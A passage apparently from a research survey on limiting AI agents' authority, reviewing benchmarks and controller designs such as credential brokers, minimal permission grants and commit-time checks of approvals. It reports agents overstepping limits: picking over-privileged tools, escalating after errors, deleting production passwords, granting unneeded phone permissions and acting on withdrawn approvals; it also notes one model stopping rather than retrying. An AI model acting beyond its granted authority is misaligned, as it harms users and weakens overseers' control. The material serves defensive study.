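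Keeping the credential outside the sandbox is safer, because the agent cannot leak a key it never receives. Codex's cloud service makes secrets available while it prepares the machine, then removes them before the agent starts. Claude Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited token for the session. That token can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's login.

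Some tasks need a credential while the agent is working. Claude Code on the web handles this with a separate proxy for GitHub, where many developers store their code. The agent has a limited credential that works only with the proxy. When the agent tries to upload code, the proxy checks the credential and the destination branch, then attaches the real token and forwards the request. Bhushan recommends this arrangement more generally, with a trusted broker that adds a short-lived credential only after a policy check succeeds.

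The policy check is essential because an agent can misuse a credential through a broker without having a copy of it. If the broker added the payment key to every transfer, the agent could still make unapproved payments. For the invoice, the broker should add the key only to the approved transfer of £1,840 to Acme's account on record, and refuse to repeat it. The broker also needs careful testing because, in Anthropic's experience, established isolation software held up and the faults appeared in the components the company had built around it.

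## Whether agents limit themselves without a controller

Every approach so far restrains the agent from outside, on the assumption that it would otherwise use more authority than its task requires. Much of the controller would be unnecessary if developers could train models not to do this. If they cannot, leaving the agent some choice weakens any design that does so, including a sandbox with broad limits or a grant that allows several ways of doing the task.

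AuthBench showed that models are poor at writing down which permissions a task needs. A model that fails this test could still behave well when carrying out tasks, so the most important evidence here is what models choose and do on ordinary requests, with no attacker involved.

### Four tests without an attacker

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on requests about email, online shopping and files. In one part, the model picked one of 20 skills. In the other, it received the right skill with its full instructions and chose from about 60 tools. Each skill and tool had one of five privilege levels, from viewing information to bulk or administrative control, but the models could not see these levels. The models only named their choices and did not run them.

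Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built ToolPrivBench in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each scenario offers three standard tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six can complete the task alone. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the ordinary personnel system or by writing directly to the employee database. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, but a second call works.

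*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called OverEager-Gen to test coding agents in real folders with their permission gate off. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files and the only copy of some production passwords. Deleting the passwords triggers one of the scenario's traps.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested agents that operate Android apps. The researchers inserted a permission pop-up at the third step of each task. Some of the permissions were necessary, such as notifications for an alarm. Others were for a convenience nobody had asked for, such as microphone access so that the user could stop the alarm by voice.

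| Test | Scale | What counts as a failure | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTIS, choosing a skill | 10 models, 600 requests | A skill with more privilege than necessary, or no usable answer | 35.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 52.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| FORTIS, choosing tools | 10 models, 1,543 requests | Any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, or no usable answer | 45.2% (Qwen 3.6-Max) to 66.6% (GPT-5.4) |
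| ToolPrivBench | 11 models, 544 scenarios | Using a powerful tool before trying every standard one | 2.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 64.9% (Qwen3-8B) |
| OverEager-Gen | 4 coding agents, 6 models, 500 scenarios | Triggering at least one trap | 0.2% (OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.7) to 27.7% (Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Mobile pop-ups | 4 models, 1,072 trials | Pressing "allow" on an unneeded permission | 25.6% (GPT-5) to 69.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) |

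GPT-5.4 has the worst FORTIS rate for choosing tools partly because it gave no usable answer to 22.8% of the requests. It chose an unnecessary tool in 43.8%, the lowest share of any model. The failure rate also leaves out cases where the model chose too few tools, which Li and colleagues' figures imply happened in 17% to 29% of the requests. The models therefore erred in both directions, as they did on AuthBench, although Li and colleagues conclude that models always err towards more privilege.

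### Vague requests and familiar apps

FORTIS found that models chose the wrong skill in 3.3% to 16.7% of cases when the request made the necessary scope clear. The rate was 75.3% to 87.3% when the wording suggested a wider scope than the task needed, though some of those choices may have reflected reasonable readings of an ambiguous request.

The tool choices are harder to excuse because each skill's instructions stated its limits in plain language. Every model still failed on at least 75% of requests where a broader tool was more convenient, for instance because it needed fewer arguments, and on at least 71% of requests close to the skill's limits. Li and colleagues conclude that something outside the model has to enforce the limits.

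Stating the scope in the request helps. Qu and colleagues ran 76 hand-picked scenarios in Claude Code, each with and without a paragraph on what the agent was allowed to touch. Removing the paragraph raised the rate of overeager runs from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from zero to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. In the full benchmark, where several other features also varied, the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

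On phones, agents seemed to judge a permission pop-up by how well the app fitted the task. The mobile researchers showed agents an odd pop-up in which the calendar app asked for the user's contacts in order to share playlists. Agents allowed it in 6 of 41 trials when they were working on a music task and in 43 of 56 when they were working on a calendar task. In another test, agents on a calendar task granted a permission in 26 of 32 trials when the calendar app asked for it and in none of 32 when the music app did. A poor fit is a useful warning sign, but an app that fits the task can still ask for a permission the task doesn't need.

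### What agents do when a tool fails

In ToolPrivBench, agents that used powerful tools too early mostly did so because standard tools had failed. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool too early in 53 of the 544 scenarios. It had already tried two standard tools in 35 of these, one in 13, and none in five.

An independent rerun, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, isolated the effect by removing the errors. Two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios without the errors, and used one prematurely in 56.6% and 63.4% of scenarios with them.

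The rerun also revealed a gap in the benchmark's measure. The benchmark does not count a failure when an agent tries each standard tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though a second attempt at any standard tool would have worked. By this measure, Kimi K2.5 escalated prematurely in 18.0% of scenarios, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. An agent that has seen three tools fail has some reason to try a fourth, and that call is a good one for a controller to hold.

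Claude Sonnet 4.6 escalated prematurely in 1.5% of scenarios in the rerun, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is safe, and a user who is present can tell it to try again, but an agent working overnight would leave most of these tasks unfinished when a retry would have been enough.

### The same model in different harnesses

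The software around the model can matter more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of OverEager-Gen runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands asking before it continues.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, casts doubt on that explanation. The team ran 20 combinations of coding agent and model 500 times each. Overall, 19.51% of the 10,000 runs were overeager, and OpenHands with GLM-5 had the highest rate, at 57.2%. The overall rate is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the method steers runs towards scenarios that have already caused trouble and adds small nudges to the prompts and files.

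Both studies still found that the harness explained more of the variation than the model did. In the follow-up, the harness explained 56% and the model 21%, with the rest due to particular pairings of the two. A developer who has measured a model's restraint in one product therefore can't assume it will be the same in another.

### Asking for restraint

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model to use as little privilege as it can. The rerun of ToolPrivBench tested this instruction alone and together with a label on each tool, which gave its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model:

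| What the model received | Escalated prematurely | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the escalation. The instruction had a larger effect, probably because it also told the model to retry at the same privilege level. Labels that gave each tool's response time instead of its privilege did not reduce premature escalation in any of the eight models, so the content of the label mattered.

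Asking an agent for restraint can also make it refuse permissions the task needs. In the mobile study, a one-line reminder cut GPT-5's unneeded grants from 25.6% to 2.6%, but its necessary grants also fell, from 67.6% to 34.9%. Gemini 3 Flash responded better, with unneeded grants falling from 69.2% to 22.7% and necessary ones only from 100% to 94.0%. A longer prompt with a step-by-step check nearly eliminated unneeded grants for all four models, but none of them granted more than 53% of the necessary ones.

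### Training for restraint

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not teach it to choose weaker tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its rate of premature escalation rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's escalation rate fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%.

Training models specifically to limit their use of privilege works better. Yang and colleagues trained models on worked examples of restrained tool use, then rewarded them for completing simulated tasks with standard tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and a smaller reasoning model reached 18.9%. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

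The strongest result comes from *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, an August 2026 study by Alexander Tu and Michael Tu. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 1,500 synthetic tasks involving terminal commands and calls to outside tools. Software outside the model scores each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting a wide area, and leaving lasting changes. The software scores each action before it runs and again from its observed effects, then keeps the higher score.

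Let **z**<sub>τ</sub> be the highest score reached on each of the six during a run τ, and **z**<sub>req</sub>(*x*) the scores that a reviewed specification allows for task *x*. The excess authority is

Δ(τ, *x*) = max(**z**<sub>τ</sub> − **z**<sub>req</sub>(*x*), 0),

with the maximum taken separately for each kind. If the task is to read a bug report and suggest a fix, editing the code produces an excess score for changing data. Using less authority than the specification allows earns nothing extra. The reward gives a weight of 0.60 to completing the task and 0.20 to gathering the necessary evidence. It subtracts penalties for excess authority (0.20), forbidden reads (0.12) and the severity of blocked actions, which has the largest weight of all (0.75).

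On 500 held-out tasks, training reduced excess-authority errors from 132 in 2,896 runs (4.56%) to 23 (0.79%). The error counts appear to cover only runs that completed the task, because the 23 errors and 2,852 safe completions add up to the 2,875 completed runs. The trained model completed 99.27% of runs, compared with about 69% for the untrained model by the same arithmetic, so it did not reduce errors by completing fewer tasks.

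Both figures describe the best of three training runs. On a routine set of 206 tasks, that run completed 97.63% safely and the other two about 86%. The researchers chose the run using those tasks, which are also among the 500, so the headline result is probably somewhat too high.

The trained model safely completed all 1,020 runs on new types of task in the same environment, compared with 689 for the untrained model. It improved little or not at all on other people's benchmarks. It escalated prematurely in 45.0% of ToolPrivBench scenarios, compared with 45.2% before training. On FORTIS, its rate of over-privileged tool choices fell from 43.28% to 40.72%, counting only requests for which every tested model gave a usable answer.

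Tu and Tu then trained it on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench. Premature escalation fell to 38.05%, or 26.65% with an explicit instruction to limit privilege, and the model completed slightly more of the benchmark's tasks than before. Training can therefore reduce premature escalation without making a model less useful, but so far the improvement has transferred mainly to situations that resemble the training. Tu and Tu recommend this training as an addition to permission gates and sandboxes.

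### A low error rate over many tasks

Suppose the 0.79% rate held in everyday work. An agent would exceed its authority in about eight of every 1,000 tasks. If *p* is the chance of an error in one task and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The chance of at least one error is about 55% over 100 tasks, and an error is almost certain over 1,000. A user who sets a dozen tasks a day would see an error roughly every ten days. Many errors would be trivial, such as reading one record too many, but the average error rate does not limit how severe the worst error can be.

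Real errors would also come in clusters. If a company's personnel system goes down for an hour, every agent that uses it will face the kind of errors that sharply raised the rates in ToolPrivBench. A rate measured on ordinary days would poorly predict how agents behave during that hour, but a rule against writing directly to the employee database would still apply.

Fewer excessive actions get past a controller when the agent also limits itself. Suppose a reviewer misses 17% of excessive actions, the rate Anthropic first published for auto mode, and each error involves one such action. In 1,000 tasks, about eight of the untrained model's 46 errors would get through, compared with an expected 1.4 of the trained model's eight. This assumes the reviewer is no worse at catching the errors that remain after training, which may be optimistic if those are the ambiguous cases. A restrained agent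 also triggers fewer refusals and permission requests, so people have fewer to read.

An agent can also limit itself within what a grant allows. In the invoice task, the controller allows the agent to open every order in the purchase-order folder, so only the agent's own restraint would make it stop after finding the right one.

### A test of whether the controller adds anything

A fair test would run the same agent on the same tasks, with the controller randomly set either to enforce its decisions or only to record what it would have blocked or held. Reviewers who did not know which setting was used would judge which effects went beyond the user's request, without relying on the controller's rules. The tasks would need to include vague requests, unfamiliar tools, outages and planted instructions. Payments and other permanent actions would have to go through simulated services.

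If agents caused equally little harm with and without the controller, the controller would add only delay and false denials on those tasks. Showing this for rare errors takes a very large sample. When a test of *n* independent tasks finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that an agent without a controller causes serious harm in fewer than one task in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 tasks with no such harm.

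None of these studies ran that comparison. Even after extra training and an explicit instruction, the model still escalated too early in more than a quarter of ToolPrivBench scenarios, so it would be unlikely to pass yet.

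## Whether a task has one smallest permission set

To measure whether an agent used too much authority, a benchmark must specify how little would have been enough. Inference and contraction also depend on this minimum, since both aim for the smallest grant that lets the agent finish. However, some tasks have no single smallest grant. Two grants can allow different things even though removing any permission from either would stop the agent from finishing, and deciding which is smaller requires deciding which risks matter more.

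### Comparing grants by what they allow

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, an October 2026 study by Xin Xu of Carnegie Mellon University, compares grants by their footprints. Each permission *s* allows a set of operations, *M*(*s*). The footprint of a grant *F* contains every operation that at least one of its permissions allows:

*A*(*F*) = ⋃<sub>*s* ∈ *F*</sub> *M*(*s*).

If a task consists of the operations *T*, the grant is sufficient when *T* ⊆ *A*(*F*). One grant is smaller than another when its footprint lies strictly inside the other's, and a sufficient grant is minimal when no other sufficient grant is smaller. You can't reliably tell from permissions' names which grant is smaller. For example, Google's `adsense` allows everything `adsense.readonly` does, though the two look like separate permissions.

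A simplified version of the invoice task shows how two grants can both be minimal:

| Permission | Operations it allows |
|---|---|
| Read mail | Open the invoice, read every message |
| Read files | Open the purchase order, read earlier versions of files |
| View documents | Open the invoice, open the purchase order, view colleagues' shared documents |
| Make payments | Make a payment |

The agent can finish the task with "View documents" and "Make payments", or with "Read mail", "Read files" and "Make payments". Neither footprint contains the other, because only the first grant lets the agent view colleagues' shared documents, and only the second lets it read every message and earlier versions of files.

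To find such grants systematically, list the permissions that allow each operation in the task:

- Open the invoice: "Read mail" or "View documents"
- Open the purchase order: "Read files" or "View documents"
- Make a payment: "Make payments"

A hitting set contains at least one permission from every list, so it is always a sufficient grant. It is minimal if removing any one of its permissions would leave some list with no permission in the set. The two grants above are the only minimal hitting sets.

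The last step is still to compare the footprints. Suppose the service also offered "Manage files", which allows everything "Read files" does plus deleting files. "Read mail", "Manage files" and "Make payments" would be a minimal hitting set, since removing any of the three would leave the agent unable to do the task. It would not be a minimal grant, because replacing "Manage files" with "Read files" gives a smaller footprint.

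MiniScope's integer program would return one of the two minimal grants, depending on its weights. Removing permissions one at a time would also leave one of them, depending on the order of removal.

### Microsoft's and Google's permission tables

Xu measured how often this happens in two published tables. One lists 919 permissions for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft services such as Outlook and Teams. The other covers 23,852 methods in 517 Google interfaces. Of the Google methods that require a permission, 46.0% accept any one of two or more permissions, and one method has 73 alternatives.

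The study generated tasks from the tables and found every minimal grant for each:

| Tasks | Number | No unique minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph, program acting for a work user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft Graph, program acting on its own | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft Graph, program acting for a personal user | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all methods for one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random sets of two, three or five methods | 25,020 | 3.4% to 4.0% |

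The 33.3% is only eight tasks. Xu attributes Google's lower rate to its finer permissions within each service. Many affected tasks also repeat the same choice, so the 90 Google resource tasks without a unique minimum involve only 24 distinct sets of competing grants.

These percentages describe the tables, not how often a working agent would face the problem. A Graph task in the study is a group of 2 to 12 endpoints (addresses that each offer an operation) whose paths begin the same way. Real requests may need only one or two of those operations, or combine several services. An agent that always does the same job might face an ambiguous choice every day or never, depending on the job.

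The competing grants can differ greatly in size. The median ratio of the largest footprint to the smallest was 2.0 for Google and over 3 for the two main types of Graph access. At the extremes, minimal grants for editing a message in a Teams channel allowed between 6 and 265 operations, and those for managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, allowed between 248 and 12,247.

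### The BigQuery choice

One of Xu's tasks is to read information about projects in BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets. It has two minimal grants, each with a single permission:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Other methods | 142 | 504 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

The `bigquery` permission covers fewer methods and services, but a misled agent could use it to alter or delete data. The read-only permission limits changes but exposes information from many more services. Despite its name, it covers 61 methods that Xu counts as changing something. Xu classifies methods mainly by the type of web request they use, so some of the 61 may only read data.

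The better choice depends on how much riskier the company considers methods that change something. Suppose one such method is as risky as *w* methods that don't. The risk score is then 142 + 144*w* for `bigquery` and 504 + 61*w* for the read-only permission, and the two are equal when *w* is about 4.4. A company that sets *w* at 3 should choose `bigquery`, which has the lower score, 574 against 687. One that sets it at 9 should choose the read-only permission, which scores 1,053 against 1,438.

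Other choices are less sensitive to *w*. On Microsoft Graph, a program can manage application registrations with one permission that reaches 243 endpoints, 153 of which change something, or with a pair of permissions that reach 297 endpoints, only 20 of which do. The pair has the lower score whenever *w* is above about 1.4, so most companies worried about unwanted changes would choose it. Neither calculation depends on what the data contain, so a method that reads salaries counts the same as one that reads a list of server locations.

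### What a single privilege score leaves out

Microsoft assigns nearly every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. FORTIS similarly scores a set of tools by its highest privilege level, using the number of tools to break ties. This is reasonable within FORTIS because each request has only one least-privileged skill by design. Microsoft and Google did not design their permissions to give each task a single least-privileged set.

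Xu scored each grant by its highest Microsoft level. Among pairs of competing minimal grants, 67.4% tied when the program acted for a work user, and 74.4% tied when it acted on its own. In one tied pair, one permission reaches 355 endpoints and the other reaches 11. Both are at level 4, which may be fair because the task includes creating permission grants, so either permission might let an agent grant further access. But an approver can't tell from the shared level that one of them also opens hundreds of other endpoints.

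Much of this happens simply because the levels are coarse. Microsoft's levels also tied about 61% of pairs in which one grant clearly allowed less than the other. When Xu counted each distinct pair once, the difference between the two tie rates nearly disappeared (−0.6 and +3.2 percentage points).

A finer scale would break more ties, but it would reflect somebody's preference. Xu compared grants on four measures: operations allowed, operations that change something, services reached, and whether the grant includes administrative functions. At least two measures ranked the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of the competing Google pairs, and for 23.4% and 15.7% of those in the two main types of Graph access. Any single score for those pairs must favour one measure over another. Xu therefore recommends that benchmarks report whether an agent chose a minimal grant and, separately, its scores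 on all four measures.

### What six models chose

Xu also asked six frontier models, each from a different company, to choose from lists of sufficient grants. In the first two tests, every option was minimal. In the third, Xu mixed minimal grants with larger ones and told the models to choose the grant with the least additional authority.

| Result | Permission names only | Names and number of operations | Minimal and larger grants mixed |
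|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 588 | 588 | 1,708 |
| Chose a minimal grant | Every option was minimal | Every option was minimal | 99.0% |
| Chose the grant with the fewest operations | 54.6% | 79.9% | 74.1% |
| Chose a grant that was smallest on all four measures | 38.9% | 52.9% | 66.7% |
| Chose a grant that another option matched or beat on every measure | 32.3% | 12.9% | 22.1% |

The 99.0% looks far better than the models' results on FORTIS, but this test was easier. The models could not request too little or invent a permission, and Xu had told them to limit authority.

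The choices in the last row are more worrying because, for each one, another option was no worse on any of the four measures and better on at least one. A preference for fewer changes or fewer services would not explain these choices, although a model might have had a reason outside the four measures. A benchmark that checked only for minimal grants would have given nearly all of them full marks.

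Showing the models the number of operations in each grant helped some more than others. Three models then chose the grant with the fewest operations at least 95.9% of the time, and the other three did so between 53.1% and 76.5% of the time. When Xu repeated choices five times at a setting that allows random variation, a model gave the same answer every time in only 73.7% of cases. A controller that leaves this decision to a model may therefore grant different permissions for the same task from one run to the next.

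### Narrower permissions and different plans

The problem would disappear for a fixed list of operations if the controller could write a permission that allowed exactly those operations. Every sufficient grant has to include them, so this permission would have the smallest footprint. Xu similarly argues that two competing footprints both contain the whole task, so a vendor permission limited to their overlap would be smaller than either. For 41.3% to 66.9% of the competing pairs, the missing permission would be an intermediate one in an area the vendor's permissions already cover, so vendors could plausibly offer it.

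A controller can also add the narrower limit itself, as Progent does with rules about a call's arguments. In the invoice task, rules that allow only Acme's messages and the purchase-order folder would block nearly all the extra operations under either grant. The choice between the grants would still matter if a call bypassed the controller, because the service would accept anything the credential allows.

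Exact permissions do not settle which operations the agent should perform. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that must prepare a report. It can either process approved records on the user's machine or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. If both reports would be good enough, the local plan is clearly less intrusive. But when one plan needs sensitive local files and another sends less sensitive data to an outside company, neither is better under every policy.

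In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) define what a task needs as a family of sets of effects. A set belongs to the family if at least one plan can complete the task using only the effects in that set. Adding effects to a set never rules out a plan, so any set that contains a member of the family is also a member. The family may still have no single smallest member. For example, one plan may have to read a local credential, while another calls a remote service instead.

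The family can also change while the request stays the same. If a developer replaces a local test program with one that reports its results to a remote server, every plan that runs the tests may now need network access. A controller cannot simply adjust permissions to match these changes because, as Zhang and Zhang point out, an attacker who alters the agent's state can also alter what the agent appears to need.

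Zhou and Zhang recommend looking first for a good enough plan that fits within the existing grant, and asking for more authority only if there isn't one. The agent may need to search before it can compare plans, but searching often takes less access than carrying out a plan, so the controller could approve a limited search first. In the invoice task, the agent could look up where the invoice and purchase order are before receiving permission to open either.

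According to Xu, Schneider's *Least Privilege and More* (2003) argues that a task's smallest permission set is not computable in general. Zhang and Zhang argue separately that a controller cannot always calculate everything an agent could do with a grant. If the grant lets the agent run shell commands, the controller would have to predict what arbitrary programs will eventually do. No general method can do this, because it would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a program will ever stop.

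Xu could find every minimal grant because the tables list a finite number of operations and each generated task was a fixed set of them. For open-ended code, Zhang and Zhang recommend an estimate that includes everything the agent could do, and possibly more. Such an estimate can show that a grant stays within a limit, but it is less useful for choosing between two grants, because the one with the larger estimate may actually allow less.

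### Acquiring permissions one step at a time

An agent often learns which operations it needs as it works, so the controller may have to choose permissions before it has the full list. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with few permissions and requesting more when necessary. Requesting permissions in stages can leave the agent with a more permissive grant than submitting the whole plan at once, as in the invoice example with MiniScope.

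This was rare in Xu's test of 23,448 artificial workflows of two to eight Google methods each. When the selector chose the narrowest minimal grant at each step, it finished with a minimal grant for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. When it chose the widest minimal grant at each step, it finished with more than the workflow's minimum in 5.5% of cases.

The result is reassuring for controllers that add permissions gradually, but each workflow Xu tested stayed within a single Google interface, where broader permissions usually include the narrower ones. The invoice task combines mail, files and payments, and one permission covers two of its steps. Xu did not test workflows like it, or any on Microsoft Graph, where competing minimal grants were much more common.

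### Stating a preference or showing the alternatives

A controller that has to choose between minimal grants must either follow a stated ranking of risks or show the alternatives to the person who approves the grant. MiniScope's default weights favour fewer operations, so it would choose `bigquery` over the read-only permission. A company more concerned about unwanted changes would have to change the weights.

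Parkinson and colleagues propose that administrators assign weights to different kinds of authority. The agent's planner would see how much each option adds to the total weight of the authority it already holds, and a refusal would list any alternative with a lower weight. They concede that the absolute weights are arbitrary, but argue that the order need not be, since platforms such as GitHub already rank roles from reading to administration. Their threefold weight for writing would favour `bigquery` if applied to single methods, though this is a cruder use than they intend.

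In Parkinson and colleagues' scheme, costs also rise as a session nears a forbidden combination of permissions, so a high cost can reveal to a misled agent which resources are sensitive. They suggest that broad cost bands may reduce this risk.

If the company states how it weighs the chosen measures, the controller can settle routine choices without interrupting anyone. Ordinary code can first discard every grant that another option matches or beats on all of those measures, which would prevent the models' least defensible choices. The remaining grants involve a trade-off. If a small change in the weights would reverse the result, or if the company has set no weights, the controller should show the options to the approver.

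For BigQuery, the request could let the approver choose between fewer services with more power to change data and more services with less. The approver would also need to know which data those services hold. Zhou and Zhang add that a request should show whether a less intrusive plan exists. An approver who sees only `bigquery` can accept or refuse it, but can't know that the agent could also finish with a grant that has fewer than half as many state-changing methods.

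## Whether an approval still holds when the action runs

Even when an approver picks the right grant, circumstances can change before the action runs. Most controllers check a call when the agent proposes it, hold it if necessary, and run it once a person or a model agrees. Critics argue that the decisive check should happen when the action takes effect, because the approval may no longer apply by then.

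Suppose the agent proposes paying the invoice by sending £1,840 to account 40118273, which the supplier records list as Acme's. The user approves the payment on Monday morning, and it waits in a queue until the afternoon. At noon the accounts department confirms that Acme has changed banks and updates the records. Nobody has altered the payment or withdrawn the approval, so a controller that relies on the morning's decision sends the money to an account Acme no longer uses. If the software instead fills in the new number just before sending, the money goes to an account the user never approved. Silverlock's rule that the software must execute the same request it checked would prevent the second mistake but not the first.

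Checking early works with any tool, and for a call that needs no approval, the gap between the check and execution is usually a fraction of a second. The gap is longest for actions held for approval, which are also the most likely to do lasting harm. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined the approval software in LangChain and OpenHands and found that neither rereads the approval or any outside facts when the tool runs. OpenAI's kit does look up the decision at that point and ties it to the call's arguments, which covers changes to the request but not to outside facts such as a bank account.

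### Five conditions at the moment of effect

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation. The commit is the last point at which a system can still withhold an effect, and the service that produces the effect must confirm five conditions there:

| Condition | In the invoice task | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| A live grant | The user's approval of this payment is still in force | The user withdraws it |
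| Current facts | The supplier records still list account 40118273 for Acme | Acme changes banks |
| Completed dependencies | The comparison of the two totals has finished | The comparison failed or is still running |
| A match between the approved and the executed effect | The service is about to send £1,840 to that account | Software substitutes another account or amount |
| An allowed execution path | The run that proposed the payment is still active | The user cancels the run, or another replaces it |

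In the example the second condition fails, so the payment service refuses, and the user can ask Acme about the new account.

The service has to check the conditions and make the change in one indivisible step. Santos-Grueiro tested a weaker version in which the software reread the approval and the resource just before writing. It caught approvals that had already been withdrawn, but missed those withdrawn between the second reading and the write. A lock or a database transaction prevents this when one service stores all the information to be checked.

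A payment usually involves systems with several owners, and a bank cannot lock a company's approval records. The approval service therefore issues a reservation, which names the exact payment, works once and expires quickly. The payment service uses it up in the same transaction that moves the money. Withdrawing the approval does not cancel a reservation already issued. If the reservation lasts for time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the payment can still go through up to τ + 2ε after issue. A reservation that lasts a few seconds is still a large improvement on an approval from Monday morning.

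### Why separate checks can each pass

A controller could meet all five conditions on paper and still send a payment that nobody has validly approved. Santos-Grueiro's example is about a support ticket, but it also applies to the invoice. Suppose the user approves the payment when Acme's supplier record is at version 7. Someone then adds a note that Acme's invoices are in dispute, which changes the record to version 8. A manager reads the note, approves the payment anyway, and later withdraws that approval.

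A controller that checks each condition separately finds a live approval, the user's. It also finds an approval based on the current record, the manager's. Both findings are correct, yet nobody who approved the payment after the note appeared still stands by it. Write *J* for an approval together with its supporting facts, and *k* for a condition. The separate checks establish only that

∀*k* ∃*J*: *J* satisfies *k*,

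whereas commit-time authorisation requires

∃*J* ∀*k*: *J* satisfies *k*.

To enforce the stronger rule, every supporting fact carries the identifier of the approval it belongs to, and the service rejects a set of facts drawn from different approvals. One complete approval is enough, so if the manager had not withdrawn theirs, the payment could go ahead even though the user's approval was out of date.

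Santos-Grueiro proved these properties for a formal model in Lean, the proof checker that Agenra also uses. The proofs assume that the services report facts honestly and that the policy lists every fact that matters. The mixed-approval failure appears only in cases he constructed. These cases are a good reason to design the check carefully, but they aren't evidence that such mixtures are common.

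### Seventeen published failures

To see whether approvals fail in practice, Santos-Grueiro reviewed security advisories for flaws that the vendors of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code had already fixed. Seventeen advisories met his criteria. In five, an approval remained in effect after something it depended on had changed, such as the content of an approved script or a policy that had become stricter. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running an approved command with different arguments or in a different folder.

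The total overstates the support for the critics, because only the five cases with an intervening change show the particular danger of checking too early. The other twelve show that an approval needs to describe the whole action, and a controller could often ensure this when it first records the decision. Seven of the 17 fixes did so by widening what the product stored or what the approver saw. Thirteen of the 17 cases also concern one product, OpenClaw, and published advisories can't be used to measure how often approvals fail across all agents.

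### What agents do when their authority changes

An agent could stop by itself if it noticed the change. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks on simulated services. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each run, the approval or one of its supporting facts changed. The agent received either no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36 unless stated, in which the agent completed the task without authority. Claude Fable 5's totals are smaller because the model provider refused some of its requests.

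| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Some of the failures in the first column were unavoidable, because nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change. But 14 of the 36 changes were visible to an agent that looked again, and the models still went ahead in more than half of those runs. The three stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice. A status tool helped much less, except with GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Notices are therefore worth sending, but they can't help if the change comes after the agent's last turn. In a test with LangChain's approval software, the facts changed while the call was waiting for approval, so the model had no chance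 to intervene, and all 28 affected writes ran without authority.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss cases where an agent acts on an approval that no longer holds. On three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change to an account. Four of the five models still made the change in every run, and they received full marks because the benchmark scores only the final state of the database.

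With commit-time checks, no unauthorised write got through in any of these settings, which is unsurprising because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. The more useful finding is that agents could still do legitimate work. In one coding test, agents had to fix a bug and publish the result, but they lost permission to publish to the live service before they did so. When the service checked only that the code was unchanged, the three stronger models published to it without permission in all 12 runs. With the full check, they published nothing to the live service, and in 11 of 12 runs they followed their instructions and used a test server they had separate permission to use.

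### Following authority from step to step

Checking the final payment does not show that the earlier steps justified it. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record of the whole task outside the model. Before the agent reads any outside material, a model turns the user's request into a contract with four parts: what the agent may do and how many times, what it must do and in what order, where each important argument may come from, and how to confirm that each step worked. Ordinary code checks the contract for gaps and contradictions before the contract takes effect.

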